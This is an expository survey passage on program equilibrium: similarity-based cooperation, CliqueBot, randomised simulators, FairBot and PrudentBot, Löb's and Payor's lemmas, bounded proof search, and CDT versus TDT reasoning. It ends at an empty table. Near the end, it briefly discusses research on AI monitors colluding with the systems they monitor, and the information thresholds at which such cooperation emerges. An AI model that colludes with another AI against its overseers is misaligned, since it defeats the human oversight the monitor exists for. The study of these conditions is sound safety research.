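Caspar Oesterheld and several co-authors use similarity in a way that a causal theorist can accept. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), two people each submit a policy to play on their behalf. Before moving, each policy receives a number that indicates how different the two policies are, with some random error. In the main example, each policy has a threshold and cooperates if the number it receives is no higher than that threshold. The number is the distance between the two thresholds plus an error that is equally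 likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With thresholds of 1/2 and 3/4, the distance is 1/4, so the first policy cooperates with probability 1/4 and the second with probability 1/2.

If both thresholds are 1, both policies always cooperate. Suppose one player lowers her threshold by a small amount d to try to gain. Her policy now defects with probability 2d, because the threshold has fallen by d and the perceived distance has risen by d. The other policy defects with probability d, because its perceived distance has risen by the same amount but its threshold hasn't changed. With the standard payoffs, each player gets 1 for defecting and 2 if the other cooperates, so she expects 2d + 2(1 − d) = 2. She gains nothing, and she would lose if the other player's cooperation were worth more than 2 to her.

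It is therefore an equilibrium for both players to submit a threshold of 1, but also for both to submit the same threshold anywhere between 0 and 1, or for both to submit policies that always defect. The equilibria also depend on the kind of error. If the error follows a bell curve and the payoffs are the standard ones, the equilibrium threshold cannot be above the middle of the curve, so the policies cooperate at most half the time.

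Oesterheld and his co-authors prove that, with a suitable measure of difference, an equilibrium can support any outcome that gives both players at least what they could secure against a hostile opponent. Their construction uses a measure that is 0 if the opponent has submitted the expected policy and 1 otherwise, and each policy punishes the opponent when the measure is 1. Some of the resulting outcomes favor one player. With the standard payoffs, for example, one player might always cooperate while the other cooperates only two times in three. If the measure satisfies certain natural conditions, including that an exact copy always appears at least as similar as any other policy, the prisoner's dilemma has a unique best equilibrium, in which both players cooperate equally often.

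These are ordinary Nash equilibria between the people who submit the policies. Someone who submits a different threshold changes the number the other policy receives, so she has a causal reason not to lower hers. She needs a measure that she can trust and that responds to what she submits, but she doesn't need TDT or a view about whether the two policies run the same computation. In the simplest case, the measure shows only whether the two programs have exactly the same text, which is enough for CliqueBot, a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself.

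## Programs that recognise or simulate each other

CliqueBot comes from the study of program games, in which each player submits a program instead of choosing a move, without knowing what the other has submitted. Each program then receives the other's source code as input and outputs "cooperate" or "defect", and the players get the usual payoffs. A program may ignore the code it receives, run it, or cooperate only if that code contains a particular word. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, so neither player would gain by switching programs while the other's program stayed the same.

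### Recognising a copy

CliqueBot decides by comparing the two texts. The table gives CliqueBot's results against itself, CooperateBot and DefectBot (which always defects), with Row's payoff first.

| | Column: CooperateBot | Column: DefectBot | Column: CliqueBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row: CooperateBot** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **Row: DefectBot** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Row: CliqueBot** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

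If Column submits CliqueBot, Row gets 2 by submitting it too. CliqueBot defects against any program whose text differs from its own, so Row gets at most 1 by submitting anything else. Both players submitting CliqueBot is therefore an equilibrium, and the two programs cooperate. The usual argument for defection fails because it assumes that Column's move stays the same whatever Row does. Row can't affect which program Column submits, but that program takes Row's program as input, so Row's choice can affect Column's move.

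Researchers discovered this program several times. Preston McAfee described it in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988, and Ariel Rubinstein included it in a 1998 book on bounded rationality. Tennenholtz named the concept in *Program Equilibrium* (2004), basing it on John von Neumann's idea that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. His example is a pair of programmers who each decide whether to open their private disk space to public use.

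CliqueBot's weakness is that it defects against any program whose text differs from its own. If Ann and Bob both write CliqueBot, but Bob adds a comment or renames a variable, both programs defect and each player gets 1, although both players wanted to cooperate. Howard had already noticed that a few extra spaces would have this effect. In *49*, an episode of Filan's podcast on AI safety (Filan, 2026), Caspar Oesterheld pointed out that "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate" expresses the same rule as CliqueBot's but would still fail the comparison.

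Two identical CliqueBots remain in equilibrium, since neither player gains by adding a comment. But players who write their programs separately are unlikely to produce identical text. If they can talk beforehand, one can send the other the exact text, and they don't need a binding agreement because neither would gain by submitting something else. The economist Mikio Nakayama generalised Howard's program to one that also recognises similar programs. However, no algorithm can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they always behave alike, so a test that accepts only equivalent programs will wrongly reject some equivalent pairs.

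### The folk theorem

Rubinstein and Tennenholtz each proved a folk theorem for program games, showing that many other outcomes can be equilibria. In Tennenholtz's version, a set of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium if and only if the players can produce it by choosing their moves independently, at random if they like, and it gives each player at least her minimax payoff. A player's minimax payoff is the most she can get when the others try to keep her payoff as low as possible.

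The proof extends the idea behind CliqueBot. All the players submit the same text, which lists each player's strategy and the strategies the others would use to hold any one player to her minimax payoff. If the texts match, each program plays its player's listed strategy. If one player's text differs, the other programs hold her to her minimax payoff, so she cannot gain by deviating.

In the prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs, the minimax payoff is 1, because a player can always get at least that much by defecting. If Row cooperates with probability x and Column with probability y, Row's expected payoff is 1 − x + 2y and Column's is 1 − y + 2x. Both are at least 1 as long as neither player cooperates more than twice as often as the other. This condition holds for exactly half of the square of possible pairs (x, y), including mutual defection.

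As with the similarity-based policies, some of these equilibria are very unequal. In an example that Oesterheld gave Filan, one player always cooperates and the other cooperates 60% of the time. With the standard payoffs, the first player gets 1.2 and the second gets 2.4. Letting programs read each other therefore makes cooperation possible, but other outcomes are also stable, so the players still have to settle on an equilibrium.

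Tennenholtz allowed only programs without loops, so every program was certain to finish. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* proves a broader folk theorem in a more general model, where players' payoffs shrink as they use more computing time. Programs that can run each other may never finish.

### Simulating the opponent

A program can run the opponent's program, giving it its own source code as input, and copy the resulting move, which avoids comparing texts. It would cooperate with CooperateBot and defect against DefectBot, whatever comments or variable names they contained. If Row had to submit this program first, Column would know that it would copy Column's move. Column would then get 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting.

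When the players submit at the same time, both may submit this program, and then neither copy ever chooses a move. The first copy has to run the second to find out what it does, but the second has to run the first, which has to run the second again, and so on without end.

The program could stop after a fixed time and cooperate, but an opponent could exploit this by stalling past the limit and then defecting. If the program defected at the limit instead, two copies would defect against each other, because the outermost simulation starts first and so runs out of time first.

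Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, repairs the program by adding a little randomness. Jessica Taylor had earlier described a similar program that consults an idealised oracle instead of running code. Oesterheld's version needs only a source of random numbers and a small probability e:

1. With probability e, cooperate without running anything.
2. Otherwise, run the opponent's program on this program's source code and copy its move.

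When two of these randomised simulators meet, each program in the chain of simulations has probability e of ending it. The probability of at least n simulations is (1 − e)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows, so the chain ends with probability 1. The expected number of simulations is (1 − e)/e, which is 9 when e is 0.1 and 99 when e is 0.01.

The two simulators always cooperate with each other, because the chain of simulations can end only when a program cooperates without running anything, and every program further out copies that move. The two programs need not use the same value of e. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022) observes that one of them can set it to zero, provided the other does not. The paper also proves that the simulator cooperates with FairBot, a program that searches for a proof that its opponent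 will cooperate. CliqueBot defects against the simulator because it defects against any program whose text differs from its own.

To check that two simulators are in equilibrium, suppose that Column submits one and Row submits some program that cooperates against it with probability x. Row's program receives the same input in the simulation as in the real run, so it has the same probability of cooperating in both. Column's simulator therefore cooperates with probability e + (1 − e)x, and Row's expected payoff is

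1 − x + 2[e + (1 − e)x] = 1 + 2e + x(1 − 2e)

If e is below one half, Row's expected payoff increases with x, so always cooperating is Row's best reply. With e at 0.1, for example, Row gets 2 by always cooperating and 1.2 by always defecting. If e is exactly one half, Row gets 2 whatever x is, and if e is larger, Row does better by defecting. Two simulators are therefore in equilibrium as long as neither one's e is above one half.

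The limit depends on the payoffs. If cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player b, the condition is (1 − e) × b ≥ c. In his 2022 note, Oesterheld uses payoffs for which c is 1 and b is 3, so e can be as high as two thirds. The condition for a TDT agent facing a possible copy is almost the same, q × b > c, where q is the probability that the opponent runs the same computation. Here, 1 − e is instead the probability that the opponent's program will run yours and copy its move.

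### The link with repeated games

Oesterheld compares the simulator to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Cooperating without a simulation corresponds to cooperating in the first round, and the move seen in each simulation corresponds to the previous move that tit for tat copies. He also shows how to turn other strategies that respond only to the opponent's last move into programs, and proves that the programs inherit properties of those strategies.

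One such property is how much an opponent can exploit them. Tit for tat loses a little to a player who always defects, because it cooperates in the first round. The simulator similarly gets 1 − e against DefectBot, which gets 1 + 2e. A smaller e reduces the loss but lengthens the chain of simulations. In his conversation with Filan, Oesterheld agreed that much of this computation is wasted and suggested that a clever compiler could recognise the pattern and skip the simulations.

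The simulator also cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2, when it could have had 3 by defecting. Oesterheld is not sure that this is a mistake, because whoever wrote CooperateBot might have chosen it at random from a series of programs that starts with it. The second program cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot, the third only with programs that cooperate with the second, and so on. Suppose that each program is 1 − e times as likely as the one before it. Defecting against any of them gains 1 if you meet it but loses 2 if you meet the next, so cooperating is at least as good when 2(1 − e) ≥ 1, which is again the condition that e is at most one half. This reason to cooperate does not apply against an opponent that nobody designed with strategy in mind.

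### More than two players

With three players, a program that simulates both opponents may never finish, because each simulated program may start two more simulations. Let e be the probability that a program stops without simulating anyone. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) shows that if e is below one half, the probability that the process finishes is at most e/(1 − e), or about 11% when e is 0.1.

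Sometimes one simulation is enough. In their three-player prisoner's dilemma, each player either gives 1 to everyone, herself included, or keeps 2 for herself. Each program cooperates with probability e, and otherwise simulates one of the other two at random and copies its move. Suppose that one player deviates and defects with probability q. Let p be the probability that each of the others defects as a result. Each of them may simulate the deviator or the remaining player, so

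p = ½(1 − e)q + ½(1 − e)p, which gives p = q(1 − e)/(1 + e)

A player who defects gains q but loses 2p because the others defect too. If e is at most one third, the loss is at least as large as the gain, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

This works because the players can punish a defector by defecting against everyone. In another game that Cooper and colleagues describe, the first player can punish only by taking money from one of the other two players and giving it to the other, so she needs to know who defected first. If she simulates the second player and sees him defect, he may be defecting only because he simulated the third player and saw that player defect.

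In their solution, each program picks a random simulation depth before it runs any simulations. It then runs all the programs at smaller depths by controlling the random numbers they receive. The depths keep falling, so the process ends, and the simulated moves form a history that shows the first defection. The number of simulations still multiplies at each level, so when e is small, the expected running time is infinite even though the programs finish with probability 1. Storing and reusing each result makes the expected running time finite.

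This achieves more when the programs have access to the same random numbers. For that case, Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem covering all payoffs that the players could produce by coordinating their moves and that give each player strictly more than her minimax payoff. If each program has its own random numbers, some of these payoffs cannot be reached in equilibrium.

Cooper and colleagues illustrate the limit of simulation with three pirates dividing 30 pieces of gold. If all of them cooperate, they get 10 each. If only the first pirate tries to run off with the gold, he gets 14. The other two can reduce his share to 9, but only if both hire lawyers. Without shared random numbers, one may detect his defection in a simulation when the other does not, and a single lawyer has no effect. Cooper and colleagues prove that programs that rely on simulation cannot sustain full cooperation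 here, apart from programs that punish by never halting. Programs that compare texts, as in Tennenholtz's proof, can sustain it.

This limit does not affect games in which each player's move adds a separate amount to everyone's payoff, such as the prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs. In these games, even without shared random numbers, the new programs can reach any payoffs that are strictly above the minimax and that the players could produce independently. They can therefore support unequal bargains as well as full cooperation.

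### What the players have to believe

The players don't need to accept TDT for any of these results. CDT is enough, because the program Row submits causally affects the move Column's program makes, and CDT takes that effect into account. If Row expects Column to submit CliqueBot, CDT therefore assigns a payoff of 2 to submitting CliqueBot and at most 1 to submitting any other program. Row need not think that Column reasons similarly, or that their choices are connected except through the programs.

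Timing also matters. Row chooses a program before Column's program reads it, so submitting a program is like cultivating a disposition to take one box before the Predictor makes its forecast. If Row could secretly change the program's move after Column's program had read it, CDT would recommend changing it to defection. The results therefore depend on the move coming from the same code that the other program reads.

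People will not always want to reveal their code. Oesterheld told Filan that a charity could publish the program that decides how much it donates to other charities, whereas trading firms have good reason to keep their programs secret from competitors. Even when both players reveal their code, a causal reasoner's best submission depends on what she expects the other player to submit. If she expects DefectBot, submitting either CliqueBot or DefectBot gets her 1, while submitting the randomised simulator gets her e less.

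## Programs that prove things about each other

A program can search for a proof of what its opponent will do, instead of comparing texts or running the opponent's code. Barasz, Christiano and four co-authors, including Yudkowsky, developed this approach at a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, 2014).

### FairBot and the apparent regress

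Their programs look for proofs in Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Source code is text, and numbers can encode text, so PA can prove statements about what programs do. FairBot follows a simple rule:

1. Search PA for a proof that the opponent cooperates with FairBot.
2. If there is one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.

The search has no length limit, so this version of FairBot is a mathematical idealisation that nobody could run.

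Logicians call a proof system sound if everything it proves is true. If PA is sound, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because FairBot cooperates only when PA proves that the opponent cooperates too. There is no proof that DefectBot cooperates, so FairBot defects against it and gets 1. It is easy to prove that CooperateBot cooperates, so FairBot cooperates with it.

A FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed in an unpublished draft, even though it seems that neither can go first. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports putting a version of this puzzle to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, all of whom either expected defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

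### Löb's theorem

Let ⊢ P mean that PA proves P, and let □P be the arithmetical statement that a proof of P in PA exists. Martin Löb proved in 1955 that

if ⊢ □P → P, then ⊢ P.

PA is sound if every statement it proves is true. By Löb's theorem, however, PA can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only for statements P that it can prove anyway. Critch's example is the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture. If PA proved "if the Riemann hypothesis is provable, then it is true", PA would also prove the hypothesis, and would be unsound if the hypothesis were false.

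The proof uses three facts about provability:

- **Fact 1.** If ⊢ P, then ⊢ □P, because PA can check any particular proof.
- **Fact 2.** ⊢ □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q), because one can join a proof of P → Q to a proof of P.
- **Fact 3.** ⊢ □P → □□P, because PA can carry out the reasoning behind the first fact.

The proof also needs a sentence that refers to itself. The diagonal lemma, a standard construction, gives a sentence L that PA proves equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". Now suppose that ⊢ □P → P.

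1. ⊢ L → (□L → P), by the construction of L.
2. ⊢ □L → (□□L → □P), from 1 by facts 1 and 2.
3. ⊢ □L → □□L, by fact 3.
4. ⊢ □L → □P, from 2 and 3.
5. ⊢ □L → P, from 4 and the supposition.
6. ⊢ L, because L is equivalent to line 5.
7. ⊢ □L, from 6 by fact 1.
8. ⊢ P, from 5 and 7.

Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI Safety* that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem. If P is a falsehood such as 0 = 1, then □P → P amounts to the claim that PA is consistent. So if PA proved its own consistency, it would also prove that 0 = 1.

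### Why two FairBots cooperate

Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. A is true exactly when B is provable, and B is true exactly when A is provable. PA can prove both equivalences from the programs' code.

1. ⊢ □B → A and ⊢ □A → B, from the code.
2. ⊢ (□A and □B) → (A and B), from 1.
3. ⊢ □(A and B) → (□A and □B), since a proof of both statements gives a proof of each.
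4. ⊢ □(A and B) → (A and B), from 2 and 3.
5. ⊢ A and B, from 4 by Löb's theorem.

PA therefore proves that both programs cooperate. Each FairBot's search finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate. Neither has to cooperate first, because no step in the argument depends on either having already cooperated.

The two programs can be written in different programming languages and can even use incompatible axioms. Suppose that one FairBot adds to PA the axiom that PA is consistent, and the other adds the axiom that PA is inconsistent. Both can still use every proof in PA, which is enough for the argument to work, so they cooperate. But the FairBot with the false axiom can now be exploited. If it meets a program that cooperates only when PA proves 0 = 1, it will "prove" that this program cooperates, so it will cooperate and get 0.

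### PrudentBot

FairBot gets 2 against CooperateBot when it could have had 3. Whether a program ought to take the 3 is a question for the next section, but Barasz and colleagues think it should, and they designed PrudentBot to do so. PrudentBot cooperates only if its opponent passes two tests:

1. PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
2. PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

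PA+1 is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent. CooperateBot fails the second test because it cooperates with everyone, so PrudentBot defects against it.

The second test requires the stronger system, PA+1, to handle programs such as FairBot. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA does not prove that DefectBot cooperates. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so it could also prove that DefectBot cooperates only if PA were inconsistent. By Gödel's theorem, PA cannot rule out its own inconsistency, but PA+1 can rule out PA's inconsistency in one step.

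The difference is easy to see if we calculate the programs' moves in stages, using a method from provability logic. At stage 0, PA counts as inconsistent, so every search for a proof succeeds. At each later stage, a search succeeds if the statement to be proved was true at every earlier stage. These programs' moves soon stop changing, and the final moves are the real outcome. The last column of the table is for a weakened PrudentBot that uses PA for both tests.

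| Stage | FairBot against DefectBot | PrudentBot and FairBot | Weakened PrudentBot and FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | FairBot cooperates | Both cooperate | Both cooperate |
| 1 | FairBot defects | Both cooperate | Only FairBot cooperates |
| 2 onwards | FairBot defects | Both cooperate | Both defect |

The weakened program looks for a proof that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot at stage 0, so this search fails from stage 1 onwards. The real PrudentBot in effect looks for a proof that *if PA is consistent*, FairBot defects against DefectBot. That statement is true at stage 0, where PA is inconsistent, and at every later stage.

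Once FairBot has passed the second test, PrudentBot treats it as another FairBot would, and the five-line proof shows that the two cooperate. PrudentBot also cooperates with itself, because PA+1 proves that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot. The standard payoffs give the following results, with Row's payoff first.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
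| **DefectBot** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **FairBot** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

Against each of these four opponents, PrudentBot does at least as well as any of the other three programs would.

### No program is best against every opponent

This advantage disappears when the range of opponents is wider, because an opponent can punish or reward any feature of a program's code, however irrelevant. For any program X, someone could write an opponent that defects against X and cooperates with every other program. X gets at most 1 from that opponent, while any other program could get at least 2.

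Considering only what Barasz and colleagues call modal agents might avoid this. A modal agent's move depends only on what can be proved about how its opponent plays against it and against a fixed set of simpler programs. FairBot and PrudentBot are modal agents, but CliqueBot is not, because it distinguishes between programs that behave identically.

A modal agent that cooperates with FairBot and defects against CooperateBot must check how its opponent plays against some other program, as PrudentBot does with DefectBot. Suppose instead that a modal agent checks only how its opponent plays against the agent itself, and that it provably cooperates with FairBot. Then FairBot provably cooperates with it, just as CooperateBot does. Its check gives the same result for both opponents, so it cooperates with both.

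Even among modal agents, Barasz and colleagues find three obstacles to calling any program the best:

- **Spite.** If two modal agents ever behave differently, some third modal agent cooperates with one and defects against the other. TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. CooperateBot gets 2 from it and PrudentBot gets 1.
- **Hidden weaknesses.** JustBot cooperates with any program that provably cooperates with FairBot. It behaves exactly like FairBot against every modal agent, so no modal agent can exploit it. But a program that cooperates with FairBot's exact text and defects against everything else gets 3 from JustBot and leaves it with 0.
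- **Slow opponents.** WaitFairBot is a family of programs with a parameter K. Part of its rule is a condition that is true but provable only with the help of K + 1 added consistency axioms. Every modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot once K is large enough.

Barasz and colleagues think PrudentBot is good enough against the modal agents it would probably meet, since nobody is likely to write TrollBot or JustBot for an ordinary purpose. They have no formal definition of "good enough" and leave open whether a useful one exists.

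### Proofs of limited length

A real computer has to stop searching at some point, so Critch studied a FairBot that considers only proofs of at most k characters and defects if it finds none. Critch, Dennis and Russell call this program DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022). If k is too small for any relevant proof, two copies defect against each other. It is not obvious whether they cooperate for any larger k, since each seems to need a proof about the other's whole search, and such a proof might never fit within the limit.

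Critch answered this with a bounded version of Löb's theorem. Let □ₖP mean that P has a proof of at most k characters, and let P(k) be a statement about the number k, such as "two DUPOCs with limit k cooperate". If the system proves □ₖP(k) → P(k) for all k, then it also proves P(k) for every k above some threshold.

The theorem holds because the argument is the same for every k. A proof for a particular k is a fixed text with the number k inserted in a few places. Even when k is a billion, each inserted number has only ten digits. The length of the proof therefore grows roughly with the logarithm of k, while the limit is k characters, so the proof fits once k is large enough.

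This requires an efficient proof system. In the usual notation of PA, the number five is SSSSS0, with one S for each unit, so writing k takes more than k characters. Critch instead assumes binary notation and lets proofs use abbreviations. Fact 3 also requires a bound on the length of a proof that some shorter proof exists. If a proof has n characters, proving that it exists may take up to E(n) characters, and E applied to any fixed multiple of log k must grow more slowly than k. Critch argues that E(n) is roughly proportional to n in a well-designed system.

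He also proves that different programs with different limits cooperate if both limits are large enough and each program cooperates whenever it finds a suitable proof. Each program's search must also allow extra characters for longer opponents, because even mentioning a long program in a proof takes up space.

None of this determines how large k has to be, and Levine lists finding an explicit bound as an open problem. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) makes some progress by proving, for a specific proof system, the bound on E that Critch had assumed. It shows that E(n) grows no faster than the sixteenth power of n. This is enough for the theorem, but it is a weak guarantee because, leaving constants aside, the sixteenth power of log₂ k falls below k only when k has about 33 digits. The real threshold may be far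 lower, but nobody has calculated it.

### Rules that look cooperative and fail

Löb's theorem can lead to almost any outcome, not just cooperation, if the programs would produce that outcome on finding a proof that it will happen. In the five-and-ten problem, for instance, it led the agent to take the smaller note.

Critch and colleagues illustrate this with DUPOC's mirror image, CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. If the proof system is sound, CUPOD never exploits anyone, because it defects only when its opponent does. Two CUPODs nevertheless defect against each other if the limit is large enough. Let P be the statement that both defect. If P is provable, each program finds a proof that the other defects, and therefore defects itself. So □P → P, and P follows by Löb's theorem. Two DUPOCs cooperate, even though DUPOC defects by default.

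CUPOD also does badly when its limit is small. With a limit of ten characters, it cannot prove even that DefectBot defects, so it cooperates and gets 0. With a limit of a billion characters, about 200,000 pages, it finds the proof and defects. Critch and colleagues apply the same reasoning to human institutions that can read each other's rules, such as companies that publish their bylaws. Their results suggest that cooperating by default can lead to worse outcomes than cooperating only with assurance that the other side will cooperate.

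They left open what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD. Duclaux and colleagues answer this with a symmetry argument. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DUPOC's code produces CUPOD. In their proof system, the same swap turns any valid proof into another valid proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore make opposite moves against each other. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, whatever the limit. With the standard payoffs, DUPOC gets 3 and CUPOD gets 0. The stage method gives the same outcome for searches without a limit.

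Duclaux and colleagues also correct the earlier paper's claim about DIMCID, a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Critch and colleagues had stated that DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot, but Duclaux and colleagues prove that it defects against every opponent once its limit is large enough. If there is a proof that DIMCID defects, there is also a proof of "if DIMCID cooperates, its opponent defects", because the "if" part is false. DIMCID therefore defects if its defection is provable, and by Löb's theorem this means that its defection is provable, as in the five-and-ten problem.

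CIMCIC, another of their programs, cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". A proof that CIMCIC defects would make this conditional provable too, but CIMCIC would then cooperate, contradicting the proof. A sound proof system therefore cannot prove the conditional this way, for much the same reason that "playing chicken" blocks the bad proof in the five-and-ten problem. Two CIMCICs cooperate, and if their proof system is sound, no opponent can exploit them.

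### Proving that a search fails

PrudentBot is harder to adapt to limited proofs. Barasz and colleagues expected all their theorems to hold for bounded programs with suitable limits, but Critch and colleagues were less sure. PrudentBot's second test often requires a proof that another program's search will fail. Listing every possible proof within the limit always proves this, but it takes far too long.

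Duclaux and colleagues give an example of a search whose failure has no short proof. A program looks for a proof of at most k characters that it defects. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If it found such a proof, it would cooperate, and the proof would be false. It therefore finds none and defects, although no proof of at most k characters shows that it will.

Their bounded PrudentBot uses one proof system and one limit for both tests. It cooperates with DUPOC and with a copy of itself if the required proofs fit within that limit, and defects against both if they don't. Whether they fit depends on an unsolved problem in logic, which is whether a system can prove, in about n characters, that it contains no contradiction of length n or less. PrudentBot's advantage over FairBot is therefore certain only for idealised programs, unless someone can show that a bounded version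 with a stronger system for its second test works as intended.

Duclaux and colleagues checked their results in Lean, a programming language in which a small, trusted program verifies every step of a proof. Of the 78 pairings among twelve programs, they settled 69 and showed that the other nine depend on open questions of this sort. AI models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of code, about 96,000 of which are for the bounded version of fact 3.

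### Payor's lemma

A different rule for cooperating makes fact 3 unnecessary. It uses a lemma due to James Payor, which Critch publicised in a 2023 post on LessWrong:

if ⊢ □(□P → P) → P, then ⊢ P.

The proof takes five lines:

1. ⊢ P → (□P → P), by logic alone.
2. ⊢ □P → □(□P → P), from 1 by facts 1 and 2.
3. ⊢ □P → P, from 2 and the assumption.
4. ⊢ □(□P → P), from 3 by fact 1.
5. ⊢ P, from 4 and the assumption.

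This proof doesn't need the self-referential sentence L either. Let E be the statement that all the players' programs cooperate. Each program cooperates if it finds a proof of "if E is provable, then E is true". So if such a proof exists, they all find it and E is true. This conditional is the assumption the lemma requires, so E is provable and everyone cooperates, however many players there are.

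The lemma does not replace Löb's theorem in the argument for FairBot, because FairBot looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates, not a proof of this conditional. With unlimited searches, the new rule is just as safe as FairBot's, because by Löb's theorem the conditional is provable only if E is too. A program that finds a proof of the conditional can therefore rely on the others to cooperate.

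The new rule can fail when searches are limited. Suppose the conditional is "if E has a proof of at most j characters, then E is true", and the program searches for proofs of up to k characters. Against DefectBot, E is false and has no proof, so the conditional is true. If k is much larger than j, the program may be able to prove that E has no proof of at most j characters. This would prove the conditional, so the program would cooperate with DefectBot and get 0. How much larger k can safely be depends on the length of the shortest proof that a search fails, a difficulty that also affects PrudentBot.

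### Which cooperators cooperate with one another

Players who write their programs separately may choose different methods. In his 2022 note, Oesterheld shows that this need not prevent cooperation. He considers FairBot, CIMCIC, PrudentBot and the randomised simulator, which cooperates outright with probability e. Any two of them cooperate with each other, after one adjustment to PrudentBot. For simplicity, he ignores limits on proof length.

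Löb's theorem also shows that FairBot and the simulator cooperate. If there is a proof that the simulator cooperates, FairBot finds it and cooperates. If FairBot cooperates, so does the simulator, whether or not it runs the simulation. So if the simulator's cooperation is provable, the simulator cooperates. Since this implication can itself be proved, Löb's theorem implies that the simulator's cooperation is provable. The proof for CIMCIC doesn't need Löb's theorem, because "if CIMCIC cooperates, the simulator cooperates" follows directly from the simulator's code.

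The original PrudentBot defects against the simulator, because the simulator cooperates with DefectBot with probability e and so fails the second test. Oesterheld changes the test to require only that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least t. PrudentBot and the simulator then cooperate if t is at most 1 − e.

With the standard payoffs and e at most one half, no opponent can get more than 2 against any of these programs, so every pair of them is also a program equilibrium. CliqueBot does not cooperate with any of them.

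### Partial knowledge of the opponent

All these results assume that each program reads the other's complete code. Duclaux and colleagues also consider programs that receive only a probability distribution over the programs their opponent might be. They are interested in AI systems that monitor one another, where a monitor that cooperated with the system it monitors would be colluding against the people who rely on them.

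They prove that partial information does not help if both players can always make their program choose a different move without changing what the opponent observes. The only pure equilibrium outcomes are then those of the original game, so in the prisoner's dilemma both players defect.

In simulations, Duclaux and colleagues matched eight programs at random and let the more successful ones become more common. When the programs could read each other's full code, every population ended in full cooperation. The outcomes of two pairings depend on how long certain proofs must be, and the researchers assumed that these proofs do not fit within the limit. On the opposite assumption, about 96% of the populations reached full cooperation.

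When the programs had only partial information, cooperation depended on whether that information passed a threshold. In one test, a program cooperated only if it was at least 80% sure that its opponent was one it would cooperate with if it knew the opponent's code. When the information about behaviour removed 47% of the uncertainty about which program the opponent was, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 48%, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required certainty before cooperating needed complete information. The exact thresholds depend on which eight programs took part and how Duclaux and colleagues measured information.

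## Whether a TDT agent cooperates after reading its opponent

A person who submits a program such as FairBot chooses it before any program has read another, and CDT and TDT largely agree about what to submit. They disagree about which move an agent should make when its own reasoning is the program being inspected and its opponent already has its code.

### Submitting a program and choosing a move

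A CDT agent that expects its opponent to submit FairBot will submit FairBot too, for the same causal reason that it would answer CliqueBot with CliqueBot. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (DiGiovanni, 2023) makes this point about conditional commitments in general, whether the programs compare texts, search for proofs or run simulations. The cooperation of Barasz and colleagues' programs is therefore no evidence for TDT.

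Suppose the CDT agent itself plays against FairBot and can choose only its move. It reasons that this move cannot affect FairBot's search, so defecting is worth 1 more whether the search succeeds or fails. The agent therefore defects. FairBot finds no proof that the agent cooperates, so it defects too, and both get 1.

A TDT agent in the same position considers what would happen if its computation returned "cooperate". FairBot would find a proof of this and cooperate, and the agent would get 2. If the computation returned "defect", both would defect and the agent would get 1. The agent therefore cooperates. This reasoning assumes that such suppositions make sense, and explaining how they do is the unsolved problem of logical counterfactuals.

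FairBot can find its proof without a theory of TDT, because a finished run of any program, written out step by step, is a proof of what the program returned. If FairBot's search has no length limit and its axioms are sound, it cooperates with an agent that finishes deliberating if and only if the agent cooperates. The agent should reason from FairBot's rule instead of waiting for the search to end, which may never happen. If FairBot can only consider short proofs, the agent's deliberation may be too long for it to check. FairBot will then defect whatever the agent does, so the agent should defect too.

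### The test for each opponent

In every game, the TDT agent asks whether the opponent's move depends on the output of the agent's own computation. Let s be the probability that the opponent cooperates if that output is "cooperate", and f the probability that it cooperates if the output is "defect". With the standard payoffs, cooperating is worth 2s and defecting is worth 3f + (1 − f) = 1 + 2f. Cooperating is better if

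s − f > 1/2

The earlier threshold for similar players is the special case where s − f is the probability that the opponent runs the same computation.

| Opponent | s | f | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | TDT's move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
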